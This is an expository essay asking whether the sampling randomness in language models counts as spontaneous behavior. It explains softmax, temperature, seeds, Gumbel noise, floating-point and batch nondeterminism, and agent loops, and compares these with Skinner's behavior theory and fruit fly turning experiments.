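# Does Sampling Randomness in Language Models Count as Spontaneous Behavior?

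## What "spontaneous" means and how a language model produces text

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, and it can then answer whatever a user types in (the prompt). The same prompt does not always lead to the same answer. Someone who asks a model for a name for a grey cat in two fresh conversations may get "Ash" the first time and "Pewter" the second. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the same variation in systems that act as well as write, where repeating a request may lead to a different plan or a different edit to a piece of code.

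Animals also vary what they do when nothing around them changes. In *Brain-wide mapping of neural activity controlling zebrafish exploratory locomotion*, Dunn, Mu and colleagues (2016) filmed zebrafish larvae in evenly lit water with no explicit cues. The larvae kept swimming in short bouts a little over a second apart, sometimes turning left and sometimes right. Biologists call this spontaneous behavior. Whether a language model's changing answers deserve the same name is hard to settle, partly because "spontaneous" has more than one meaning and partly because people tend to judge both cases by the output alone.

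### Elicited and emitted behavior

Much of the vocabulary comes from the American psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose 1938 book *The Behavior of Organisms* is available from the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2016). Skinner disagreed with colleagues who assumed that all behavior was a reaction to some stimulus, even if nobody had found the stimulus yet. He agreed that some behavior is a reaction, as when a cinder in the eye makes the lid close. He described such behavior as elicited and named it "respondent". But he did not believe that any stimulus draws out the singing of a song or the painting of a picture in the same way. He described that kind of behavior as emitted and called a unit of it an "operant".

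Skinner's definition of an operant requires only that an observer can detect no stimulus that goes with the behavior on the occasions when it occurs. A stimulus may still produce the same movement at other times, as with blinking, where a deliberate blink looks much like the reflex. For a reflex, an experimenter can measure how strong the stimulus must be and how long the response takes to follow. Those quantities mean nothing without a stimulus, so he counted how often the behavior occurred and treated that frequency as its strength.

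Emitted behavior can still depend on the surroundings. In *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (American Scientist, 1957), Skinner reported work by Norman Guttman and his colleagues at Duke University, who rewarded pigeons for pecking at a disk lit with a single color. When they later stopped the rewards and varied the color, the pigeons pecked fastest at the original color and considerably more slowly at one only 10 nanometers away in wavelength. The light changes the probability of a peck but does not force it the way the cinder forces a blink. A prompt affects a model's answer in a rather similar way. It makes some answers likely and others very unlikely, and it often leaves open which of the likely ones will appear.

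Domjan (2016), in *Elicited versus emitted behavior*, argues that psychologists should drop the distinction between elicited and emitted behavior because it rests on an outdated picture of Pavlovian conditioning and does not fit the data on operant behavior. He adds that defining the two terms by the type of training that produced the behavior would make the definitions circular. These are serious objections to a theory of learning, but they do less to undermine the simpler observation that people can identify a trigger for only some behavior.

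### The weak and the strong sense of "spontaneous"

In a weak sense, behavior is spontaneous if nobody has observed a stimulus for it. Skinner quotes the physiologist Albrecht Bethe using the word this way in his 1938 book. In the strong sense, spontaneous behavior arises from processes inside the system and is not a response to a particular stimulus. Skinner moved towards the strong sense in the same passage when he remarked that spontaneous behavior does have originating forces but that they are not located in the environment. His own definition does not support this remark, because failing to find a stimulus does not show that there was none.

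Skinner was stricter fifteen years later, in *Science and Human Behavior* (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014). "Spontaneity is negative evidence," he wrote, meaning that it exposes a weakness in the current explanation but does not prove a rival one. He illustrated this with Ivan Pavlov's dogs. While studying digestion, Pavlov had trouble with saliva that flowed when a dog's mouth was empty. People called this "psychic secretion" and supposed that the dog was thinking about food. Pavlov then built a room in which the dog had little contact with the experimenter and could not hear footsteps next door or smell stray odors, and the secretion largely disappeared. He brought it back under his own control by sounding a tone and giving food along with it, until the tone alone made the saliva flow. The earlier secretion had also been a response to stimuli, which nobody had identified.

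To call behavior spontaneous in the strong sense, not just the weak one, we therefore need positive evidence of an internal process. Dunn and colleagues found some in zebrafish. They imaged the whole brain and identified groups of hindbrain cells whose activity correlated with the direction in which the fish turned. When they interfered with those cells, the fish's turns became biased to one side. This is a much better reason to call the turning internally produced than the fact that the water was empty.

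Even so, describing behavior as "internally produced" can leave its source unexplained. In a passage from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 12*, Skinner recalled late in life that he had defended the word "emitted" by pointing out that the light from a hot filament was not in the filament beforehand. He then gave that up too and decided that an operant response "simply occurred". *Skinner, Creativity, and the Problem of Spontaneous Behavior* criticizes his work for offering little explanation of where behavior comes from. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* finds the same fault in neuroscientific accounts that equate voluntary action with internally generated movement, because they concentrate on what a voluntary action is not and leave its source underspecified.

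The prompt is an obvious stimulus for the language model to answer, but nothing in it explains why the answer is "Ash" on one run and "Pewter" on the next. So if anything in the model's behavior is a candidate for spontaneity, it is the difference between the two answers, and the search for an internal source has to start there. A random number drawn inside the same computer is internal in one sense, and much of the dispute is about whether that sense is enough.

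### Variability, unpredictability and initiative

People who call a model's output spontaneous may have any of three properties in mind, and everyday objects show how easily these come apart.

Variability means that a system behaves differently under the same external conditions. For example, one press of the button on a retractable ballpoint pen pushes the tip out, and an identical press lets it back in. Anyone who has used such a pen can easily predict what it will do, and it does nothing until someone presses the button.

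A system is unpredictable to an observer who cannot tell in advance, from the information they have, what it will do. For example, a guest in an unfamiliar house cannot tell which lamp an unlabeled switch controls. The switch controls the same lamp every time and responds only when someone presses it. The definition has to mention the observer because the owner of the house already knows which lamp it is.

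Initiative is starting an activity, or setting its aim, without being triggered or instructed to do so. For example, a man might sweep the shared stairs of his building every Saturday at nine, though nobody asked him to and the stairs are often already clean. His sweeping is predictable, but it still shows initiative because he chose the task and the hour himself, even if the clock triggers him to start.

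Since each can occur without the other two, inferring one from another requires an argument, which the literature on animals does not always supply. *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* contrasts actions with responses when it discusses how activity is initiated. It counts a behavior as an action if it is impossible to find an eliciting stimulus, or if the behavior's timing or size varies so widely that the word "response" becomes useless. The second criterion treats variability as sufficient for initiative. A slot machine meets that criterion, though not the first, because identical pulls of the lever produce payouts ranging from nothing to the jackpot. The flies discussed in the paper also meet the first criterion, because they keep turning when nothing in their surroundings changes.

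Neither variability nor unpredictability requires randomness. *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* describes a fully deterministic exploration mechanism that produces varied behavior, and the exact source of the variation looks "indecipherable" to an observer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) wrote that a computer may contain a random element, an electronic equivalent of throwing a die, but that watching the machine does not normally reveal whether it has one, because choices that depend on the digits of π would look much the same.

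### How a language model produces text

With a language model, at least, nobody has to guess from the outside, because engineers built the procedure and can describe it. The model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words, taken from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal put the usual size of that list in the tens or hundreds of thousands. Everything the model writes comes from repeating one short cycle:

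1. The network receives the context, which is all the text available at that moment: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, the user's prompt, and whatever the model has already written of its answer.
2. The network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary.
3. The software turns the scores into probabilities, and a routine called the sampler draws one token.
4. The program appends that token to the context and goes back to the first step, until the answer is complete.

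In the second step, the network computes a long list of numbers, *h*, from the context and uses it to predict the next token. Each token *i* in the vocabulary has its own list, *w<sub>i</sub>*, of the same length. To score the token, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which is written *w<sub>i</sub>* · *h*. Training sets the lists *w<sub>i</sub>*, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. Because *h* changes with the context, the same token can score high after one sentence and low after another.

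Suppose that, in the grey cat example, each name is one token and the third step gives "Ash" a probability of 30 percent, "Pewter" 20 percent, and other names the rest. A routine that always picks the most probable token would in principle write "Ash" every time, while one that samples in proportion to the probabilities would write it in about three runs out of ten. The temperature setting controls how even the probabilities are, and the seed setting determines whether anyone can repeat a draw. With either routine, the network only produces the scores, and the separate routine selects the token.

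A single draw can matter a good deal because the chosen token becomes part of the context for every later one. A model that has written "Ash" instead of "Pewter" will go on to explain a name taken from fire rather than metal. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token passage could take about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> different forms, though the model gives nearly all of them a negligible probability.

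Many current systems place the model inside an agent loop, a program that repeatedly calls the model, carries out the actions it writes, and returns the results to it. A small difference in the model's wording can then change which actions the program carries out. In one of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, a customer-support agent receives the same message on several runs. It may ask a clarifying question on one run, check the customer's account on another, and recommend passing the case to a human on a third.

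### Why the question arises

Long before computers, people took unprompted movement as a sign of life. Skinner recalled in his American Scientist article that living things once stood apart because they were "spontaneous and unpredictable", and that mechanical singing birds had an awful fascination for that reason. He thought science had removed the distinction by finding subtle forces that make a mechanism appear spontaneous, and similar forces in the living organism, though it had never built a truly spontaneous machine. Turing noted that people sometimes described a computer with a random element as having free will, a phrase he declined to use himself.

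The habit survives in arguments over whether an AI system is a tool that only responds or an agent that acts on its own. People who consider it an agent sometimes cite varied output as a sign of agency, reasoning that a mere tool would do the same thing each time. *Naturalising Agent Causation* makes a reasonable related argument that an agent must initiate its actions internally to some degree, or it is only a stimulus-response machine, and that events in the environment must not determine its behavior so completely that one could predict it from them alone. A sampled answer meets the second condition, since nobody can predict "Pewter" from the prompt alone, but that doesn't mean it meets the first, because the model ordinarily produces nothing until a user types a request.

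Biologists have also compared brains with machines. *Autogenous cerebral processes* suggests that the differences between natural and artificial intelligence likely originate in brain processes that can run without external drive, including spontaneous behavior. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) recorded the turning of fruit flies in constant surroundings and compared two explanations for its variation. In the first, which they call the "robot-hypothesis", the brain is a deterministic input-output device with noise added. In the second, something inside the brain initiates the behavior, and they recommend that builders of artificial agents include such a component. A network that computes fixed scores from its context, followed by a sampler that draws at random, sounds very much like the robot in the first explanation, though how well the description fits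 depends on where the randomness enters.

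## Where the randomness in a model's output comes from

The step in which software uses the network's scores to choose one token is where a language model most resembles the robot that Maye and colleagues described. The arithmetic of this step is short enough to do by hand, and it separates the network's contribution from that of other sources. A smaller amount of variation enters earlier, inside the network's calculation, even when nobody has asked for randomness.

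### From scores to probabilities

Scores cannot serve as probabilities directly, because some of them may be negative and they do not add up to one. A formula called the softmax deals with both problems. If token *i* has the score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, the probability of the token is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*)

where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the values add up to one. Since the total includes all the tokens, raising the score of one token lowers the probability of every other.

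In a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C might have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that total gives A a probability of about 0.67, B about 0.24 and C about 0.09. Halving the temperature doubles each score before the exponential is taken, which widens A's lead over B, while doubling the temperature narrows it.

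To choose a token, the sampler lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and draws a random number between 0 and 1. It then picks the token whose stretch of the line contains that number. At temperature 1, A covers the line from 0 to 0.67, B from there to 0.91, and C the remainder. A draw of 0.85 therefore selects B. With the scores and the draw both unchanged, other temperatures lead to other tokens:

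| Temperature | A | B | C | Token selected by a draw of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | A |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | B |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | C |

(Rounding makes some rows add up to slightly more than one.)

The temperature never changes how the tokens rank by probability. Token A is the most probable at every setting, and the setting only determines how often the sampler picks a different token. A temperature of exactly zero would require dividing by zero in the formula, so software that offers a zero setting normally takes the highest-scoring token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding. Greedy decoding needs no random numbers, because the program can break even a tie for the highest score with a fixed rule, such as taking whichever token comes first in the vocabulary.

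Many systems also discard improbable tokens before drawing. In top-*k* sampling, the software keeps only the *k* most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. With *k* set to 2 in the example, A would take up about 0.73 of the line and B about 0.27, and C could never appear. In top-*p* sampling, the software keeps the smallest group of the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, so the size of the group changes from step to step. In both methods, the developer decides how much of the network's distribution the software can draw from.

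### Pseudorandom numbers and seeds

The random number normally comes from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program whose output looks random. A toy generator might start with a whole number from 0 to 15, called the seed, multiply it by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. It repeats this with each new number, and divides each result by 16 to get a value between 0 and 1. A seed of 7 leads to 6, 1, 8 and 11, which become 0.38, 0.06, 0.50 and 0.69. At temperature 1, these draws would select A, A, A and B if the probabilities stayed the same throughout. A seed of 2 leads to 13, 4, 7 and 6, which would select B, A, A and A. This generator starts repeating itself after sixteen numbers, which makes it useless in practice. Real generators have far larger internal states, but they also produce the same sequence every time they start from the same seed.

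This gives the word "random" two correct readings when people apply it to a model's output. Hydari and Iqbal separate them with a pair of expressions. Let *P* be the probabilities that the network computes, *D* the decoding procedure and *Y* the text that results. While the state of the generator is open, *Y* is a sample:

*Y* ~ *D*(*P*)

Once somebody fixes that state, which we can call *R*, along with the model's weights, the context, the decoding settings and the way the machine carries out its arithmetic, *Y* is a function of its inputs like any other:

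*Y* = *D*(*P*, *R*)

The paper compares this with a simulation that uses random numbers. A scientist can describe such a simulation using probabilities and still reproduce any run from its seed.

Hydari and Iqbal argue that whole texts repeat, not just single tokens. Suppose two copies of a model start with the same context and the same generator state. The networks compute the same probabilities and the generators produce the same draw, so the samplers pick the same token. Each copy adds that token to its context and each generator moves to the same next state, so the copies match again, and the same reasoning applies to every later token. They provide a script to test this with two copies of GPT-2, an older and fairly small model. The script sets the temperature to 0.8, so the sampler sometimes passes over the most likely token, but on an ordinary processor with matching software the two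 copies should still write the same text.

Somebody who knew the seed could therefore fully explain why a model wrote "Pewter" on one run and "Ash" on another. The network computed the same probabilities both times, but the random number generator was at a different position. The same applies to models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, the reasoning is itself a sequence of tokens, so ordinary sampling is enough to make it vary, without any random exploration inside the network. Some developers add a search procedure that generates several lines of reasoning and compares them, but that procedure is a separate program outside the network.

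### Adding the noise to the scores

There is another way to carry out the draw, which has exactly the same probabilities and makes the separateness of the noise easier to see. For each token, the software takes its own random number *u<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1 and converts it into

*g<sub>i</sub>* = −ln(−ln *u<sub>i</sub>*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Statisticians call values produced in this way Gumbel noise. The software adds *g<sub>i</sub>* to *z<sub>i</sub>* / *T* and picks the token with the highest total.

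Suppose the random numbers for A, B and C are 0.30, 0.80 and 0.50, which give noise values of about −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37. At temperature 1, adding the noise to the scores gives 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37, so B wins although A had the higher score. At temperature 0.5, the scores double and the totals become 3.81, 3.50 and 0.37, so A wins with the same noise.

It is not obvious that this contest should reproduce the softmax probabilities, but a race between alarm clocks shows why it does. Give each token a clock that rings after a random waiting time

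*t<sub>i</sub>* = −ln(*u<sub>i</sub>*) / exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*)

Such a waiting time follows an exponential distribution with rate exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*). When several of these clocks run independently, the chance that a particular one rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula. The negative logarithm of *t<sub>i</sub>* is *z<sub>i</sub>* / *T* + *g<sub>i</sub>*, so the clock that rings first belongs to the token with the highest noisy score. Each token therefore has the same probability under both procedures.

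Engineers use this form in practice. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (September 2025) describes a sampling function added to SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on servers. The function computes Gumbel noise from a seed and adds it to the scores, so the same inputs and seed give the same token at any temperature.

In this version the noise is a separate input. A programmer could compute all the noise values before the user had typed a word, save them to a file, and feed them in later. Neither the context nor the network's weights influence these values, so they count as injected noise, meaning randomness from a separate source that the system's own workings do not shape. A developer can also replace them without changing the network, as some methods for watermarking text do. The network's output still determines how much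 noise it would take to change the outcome. Noise almost never changes which token is chosen when one leads by a wide margin, but it determines the choice when two are close.

### Why answers still vary at temperature zero

People who send the same prompt repeatedly at temperature zero get different answers from commercial services, and sometimes from models on their own machines. Temperature zero means greedy decoding, which involves no random draw, so this variation must have another source. The network doesn't normally add randomness either. Developers do use randomness inside networks during training, for instance by switching off a random selection of connections at each step, but they normally disable this when the model is in use.

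Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Computers store most numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a limited number of digits and a power that sets where the point goes. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. The effect is widespread in real formats too. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, includes a program that adds eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The exact sum is zero, but the program got 102 different totals.

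A network's calculation consists largely of long sums, and the order of addition affects how they are rounded. That order depends on how busy the server is. A graphics processor, the kind of chip that usually runs these models, has many cores that work in parallel, and it is most efficient when all of them are in use. The server therefore processes requests from several users together as a batch. When the batch is large, the software can give each core whole sums to compute. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a single sum into pieces, gives the pieces to different cores, and combines the partial totals. Splitting a sum changes the order of addition, so the scores come out very slightly different. If two tokens are nearly tied for first place, the difference can reverse them. Greedy decoding then picks the other token, and every later token follows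 from a different context.

Thinking Machines Lab tested how much this matters in practice by giving a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Because only eight answers diverged there, most of the variety must have come from near-ties later in the text.

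The company then replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, a property called batch invariance. All 1,000 answers were identical. The prompt, model and temperature stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the original routines caused the variation. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a much smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to complete 1,000 requests, the first batch-invariant version took 55, and a version with an improved attention routine took 42.

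Many engineers had previously blamed the timing of the cores, saying that they finish in an unpredictable order and the processor adds up their results as they arrive. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) likewise attribute the order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab objects that the usual routines for running a language model do not add results in order of arrival, although some other routines do. It multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got the same result each time, down to the last binary digit. A later experiment also supports this objection. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) processed each text alone twice and then in a batch. The two solitary runs gave the same leading token in every valid trial.

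The server as a whole is therefore deterministic. If it received the same requests again, grouped in the same way, it would return the same answers. But each user controls only one request, and other people's requests, which the user cannot see, also affect the answer. The resulting variation looks like chance to the user but comes from unobserved conditions, as did the seemingly random salivation of Pavlov's dogs before he shut out the footsteps and smells. Unlike the sampler's noise, numerical nondeterminism arises inside the network's calculation, but what varies from run to run is still outside the model.

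### How large the numerical effect is

The size of the effect depends heavily on the number format. Of the three common formats, FP32 stores each number in 32 bits, 23 of which hold significant digits. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, of which 10 and 7 hold significant digits. Shorter formats save memory and time, so they are popular for running large models, but they round more coarsely. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared the leading token at 32,640 positions when a small model processed texts one at a time and in batches of 32. The leading token never changed in FP32, but it changed at 45 positions in FP16 and at 320, about 1 percent of the total, in BF16.

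The changes occurred only where the network's top scores were nearly tied. In another FP16 run from the same paper, all 62 changes fell at positions where the two highest scores were less than 0.05 apart. Only about 4 percent of positions were that close. The pattern was also more regular than people expect noise to be. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced identical statistics, which suggests that the software used the same order of addition for all three. At a text length of 512 tokens, batching made no difference, while at 384 tokens it affected more than half the positions for batches of 8 and 16 and none for batches of 32. The paper concludes that the disturbance is better understood as "a small set of arithmetic paths" than as noise. These results come mostly from small models on a narrow range of hardware, so the particular lengths and batch sizes will not carry over to other systems.

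A rate of 1 percent per token matters in a long text because one changed token can redirect everything after it. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how often outputs diverged within the first twenty tokens. He ran three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters at temperature zero with batches of 4, 8 and 16. In BF16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1 percent of texts, and by the twentieth token 25 percent had diverged. In FP16 the figures were 0.4 and 3.6 percent, and in FP32 no texts diverged.

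Models that reason at length have more opportunities to diverge. Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two ordinary ones with greedy decoding on mathematics and programming problems. They ran every test in twelve configurations, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors at a time, and three batch sizes. On problems from the American mathematics competition AIME, the accuracy of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve configurations in BF16. The length of its answer to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. An ordinary model of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had standard deviations of 1.7 points and about 210 tokens on the same problems. In FP32 both models were almost perfectly stable.

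The accuracy figure is less dramatic than it sounds because the AIME set contains only 30 problems, each worth more than 3 points. On a larger set called MATH500, the same reasoning model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point, even though more than 90 percent of the problems led to different texts under different arrangements in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. The model evidently reached the same answer by different routes in most cases. Yuan and colleagues changed the hardware as well as the batch size, so their numbers apply to two laboratories trying to reproduce each other's results. A single user whose requests all go to the same machines would probably see less variation.

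One of their examples shows how close the probabilities of two words can be. Where two runs diverged, the network in one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the other run, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" had 46.64 percent. The choice between these words had no mathematical significance, but the rest of the solution depended on which one the software picked.

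Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose a way to express all this on the same scale as the deliberate randomness. They ask what temperature setting would make a perfectly stable system vary as much as the real system does at a setting of zero. The answer depends on the hardware, the load and other conditions at the time, and they call its average over those conditions the background temperature.

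To estimate it, they ran a small model on their own equipment as a stable comparison. They asked it 200 questions 32 times each at many known temperatures, cut the answers off at 32 tokens, and recorded what share of the answers to each question matched the most common one. They then asked OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano the same questions 100 times each at temperature zero and looked for the known temperature with the closest pattern of matches. One comparison model gave 0.05 and another gave 0.10, so they reported the average, 0.075. Using only 30 questions, they estimated 0.065 for Google's gemini-2.0-flash and 0.015 for xAI's grok-3-mini. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4 gave the same answer every time, so its estimate was zero.

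These are pilot figures for models that newer ones have replaced. The two comparison models gave figures for gpt-4.1-nano that differed by a factor of two, and a 32-token answer is too short to show late divergence like that in the Feynman test, which began at token 103. Still, the figures give a sense of scale. At a temperature of 0.075, the sampler in the three-token example would choose B over A about once in 600,000 draws. If B trailed A by only 0.05, it would choose B about a third of the time. The comparison works reasonably well because sampling at a low temperature, like rounding error, mainly affects near-ties. It fails for large leads, because a sampler leaves every token some chance, however small, while a rounding error has a maximum size and can never overturn such a lead.

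### What it takes to remove the variation

Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can remove nearly all the variation in its text if they accept slower output. SGLang has offered an optional deterministic mode since version 0.5.3. Its developers tested the mode by submitting the same prompts 50 times in batches of different sizes. The normal mode returned up to 18 different outputs in one test, while the deterministic mode returned a single output in every test. LMSYS reported an average slowdown of about 34 percent with the two faster attention routines and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducible experiments. At release, the mode did not yet support mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of many specialized sub-networks. Many of the largest models use this design.

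By 2026, as Khatri notes, serving programs had begun to adopt batch-invariant routines, and researchers had turned to reducing the extra time and memory needed for reproducible output. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty report that making every operation invariant slows a model roughly twofold. They describe two alternatives that keep the fast arithmetic and check its results. LLM-42 compares each token with a deterministic recalculation. MarginGate recalculates only when the two leading scores are close, which on one model of 8 billion parameters meant checking about 19 percent of the steps. Another option is to calculate in FP32, but switching fully roughly doubles the memory and time required. Yuan and colleagues reduced the memory required by storing the weights in BF16 and converting them to FP32 just before each calculation. With this method, the model still produced different texts for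 fewer than 3.4 percent of their test problems.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to reduce near-ties by penalizing a small model during training whenever its two highest scores came too close together. The share of answers that changed with the batch fell from 53.8 to 38.1 percent, but accuracy on grade-school mathematics also fell, from 35.9 to 33.1 percent. The remaining near-ties were as easy to overturn as before, because training had not changed the rounding in the hardware.

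Customers of a commercial service have much less control. Some services accept a seed, but Hydari and Iqbal note that providers may promise only their best effort at repeatable output, because the equipment can change. A seed fixes the random draws but does not control which batch a request lands in. If the same prompt gets different answers at an ordinary temperature, the sampler is by far the likelier cause, but the customer cannot rule out the arithmetic from the answers alone.

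### How one token becomes a different action

In their customer-support example, Hydari and Iqbal treat each action the agent could take in a refund dispute as a single token. They give the four candidates made-up scores: 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case to a human, 1.0 for asking the customer to clarify, and −1.0 for denying the request. At temperature 1, the softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent. A random draw of 0.60 leads to a lookup, and a draw of 0.70 leads to an escalation.

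The two runs then diverge further. After the first draw, the program around the model queries the database and adds the order's details to the context, so the model's next message can refer to the delivery date or propose a refund. After the second draw, the program passes the case to an employee, and the model may never receive the order's details. Each action changes what the model reads, which changes the scores for its next action. In a real system the name of an action usually spans several tokens, so the runs separate at the first token that differs, but the consequences are the same. Temperature matters more for the choice of action than for wording. In this example, raising it from 1 to 2 increases the probability of an outright denial from about 2 percent to about 8 percent.

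Small textual differences can also have large effects without changing the type of action. In another of their examples, a data-analysis agent queries a database for customers whose status is "active" in one run, and for those whose status is "active" or "pending" in another. An observer who only counted actions would see no difference, since both runs perform a query. But the two lists of customers may differ considerably, and so may any report based on them.

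Greedy decoding would not guarantee the same actions either. If looking up the order and escalating the case were almost equally probable, the agent's choice could depend on the batch size, which varies with how many other people are using the server. An agent's inputs can also change in ways that no model setting controls. Somebody may edit a web page between two runs, or a database may respond too slowly and cause the program to try something else. The model is then responding to different inputs, so the variation in its behavior is not variability under the same external conditions, even though the user typed the same request.

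An experimenter who wants to attribute a difference to the model therefore has to hold many other factors constant. The table below is based on a typology by Hydari and Iqbal and adds the remedies for rounding described above.

| Source of variation | Where it enters | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | The sampler, after the network has computed its scores | Greedy decoding, or a fixed seed with everything else unchanged |
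| Batch size | The order of addition inside the network's calculation | Batch-invariant routines; FP32 removes most of it |
| Type and number of processors | The rounding inside the network's calculation | The same hardware arrangement on every run; FP32 removes most of it |
| Model updates | The weights that the provider has installed | A fixed copy of the model |
| Retrieved documents, stored memories and hidden instructions | The context, before the network starts | A saved copy of the exact context |
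| Retries, time limits and rules for reading the model's output | The program that runs the agent loop | The same program version, with recorded timing |
| Web pages, databases and people's replies | The results that the agent loop returns to the model | Recorded results or a frozen copy of the environment |

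## What experiments found in the spontaneous behavior of animals

An experimenter with her own copy of a language model can restore the same weights, context and seed for every trial. A biologist can keep a fly's surroundings constant but cannot return its brain to an earlier state, so a difference between two trials could have almost any internal cause. Biologists have therefore searched long, unbroken series of movements for signs of order, and more recently they have traced some of the neurons involved.

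### The fruit fly experiment

Maye and colleagues studied turning in fruit flies because they could control almost everything the fly saw. They glued each fly to a small copper hook and clamped the hook to a torque meter, which measures how hard the fly tries to turn left or right. The fly could beat its wings but stayed in place. A drum 58 millimeters across, lit evenly from behind, surrounded the fly.

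Fruit flies in free flight travel fairly straight between sudden turns of up to 90 degrees, which take about 50 milliseconds. On the torque meter, an attempt at such a turn appears as a short spike. The researchers recorded each fly for 30 minutes, and their main data were the intervals between successive spikes.

The experiment compared three groups of 13 flies. For one group, the drum was plain white and motionless, so nothing a fly did changed what it saw. For the other two groups, a fly's attempts to turn rotated the drum, much as a real turn would shift the view. One of these drums had a single black stripe, which flies tend to steer toward, so a known stimulus drove part of their behavior. The other had an even pattern of dashes with nothing to steer by.

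The flies in the white drum kept turning, and their torque fluctuated over its entire range. The robot hypothesis treats the fly as an input-output device and attributes this variation to noise. The competing hypothesis attributes most of it to an initiator inside the brain. This initiator doesn't have to involve chance, since it could follow deterministic rules and still be impossible to predict in practice.

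If an input-output device receives constant input, only noise can make its output vary, so the intervals between turns should look random. The team tested this by comparing the intervals with a series of random models, starting with the simplest.

### Comparisons with random models

In a Poisson process, an event has the same chance of occurring at every moment, however long ago the last one occurred, so longer intervals between events are exponentially rarer. Maye and colleagues generated artificial Poisson series to match the flies in the white drum. They then tested the flies and the artificial series with a method that mathematicians had developed for checking random number generators. The method treats groups of three successive intervals as points in space and computes an average from the differences between them. For a truly random series, this average approaches a known constant.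 The results for all three groups of flies were further from the constant than those for the artificial series. The flies also produced too many long intervals for a Poisson process, which rules out a fixed chance of turning at each moment.

In the two groups without a stripe, the frequency of long intervals fell roughly in proportion to *l*<sup>−*μ*</sup>, where *l* is the interval's length and *μ* is between 1 and 3. Mathematicians call this a Lévy distribution. It has a "heavy" tail, meaning that very long intervals are much more common than in a Poisson process. *Current status and future directions of Lévy walk research* describes the corresponding movement as clusters of short steps with longer steps between them, repeated at every scale. An animal that searches this way spends less time on ground it has already covered, so natural selection might favor this pattern.

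However, a heavy tail rules out very few explanations. The team also simulated a Cox process, a Poisson process whose rate varies at random, and its intervals had the same kind of tail. A fly would resemble a Cox process if chance events inside or around it kept changing how readily it turned.

To distinguish the flies from this model, the researchers examined the order of the intervals. They plotted runs of successive intervals as points in a space with one dimension per interval, then calculated the correlation dimension of those points. As the runs get longer, the estimated dimension keeps rising for a random series, because its points spread out to fill the available space, but levels off for an ordered one. It leveled off for the flies and kept rising for the Cox process. The team then shuffled each series 1,000 times to destroy the order of its intervals. The chance of getting the original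 dimension from a shuffled series was well below 5 percent for the flies and above 5 percent for the Cox process. How long a fly waited before turning therefore depended partly on what it had done before.

The paper concludes that this excludes Cox processes as the main mechanism, which is too broad. The simulated Cox process drew a fresh rate for every interval, so the order of its intervals carried no information even before shuffling. A real fly's readiness to turn might drift slowly over half an hour, perhaps because the fly is tiring. Chance would then produce stretches of short intervals and stretches of long ones, which shuffling would also break up.

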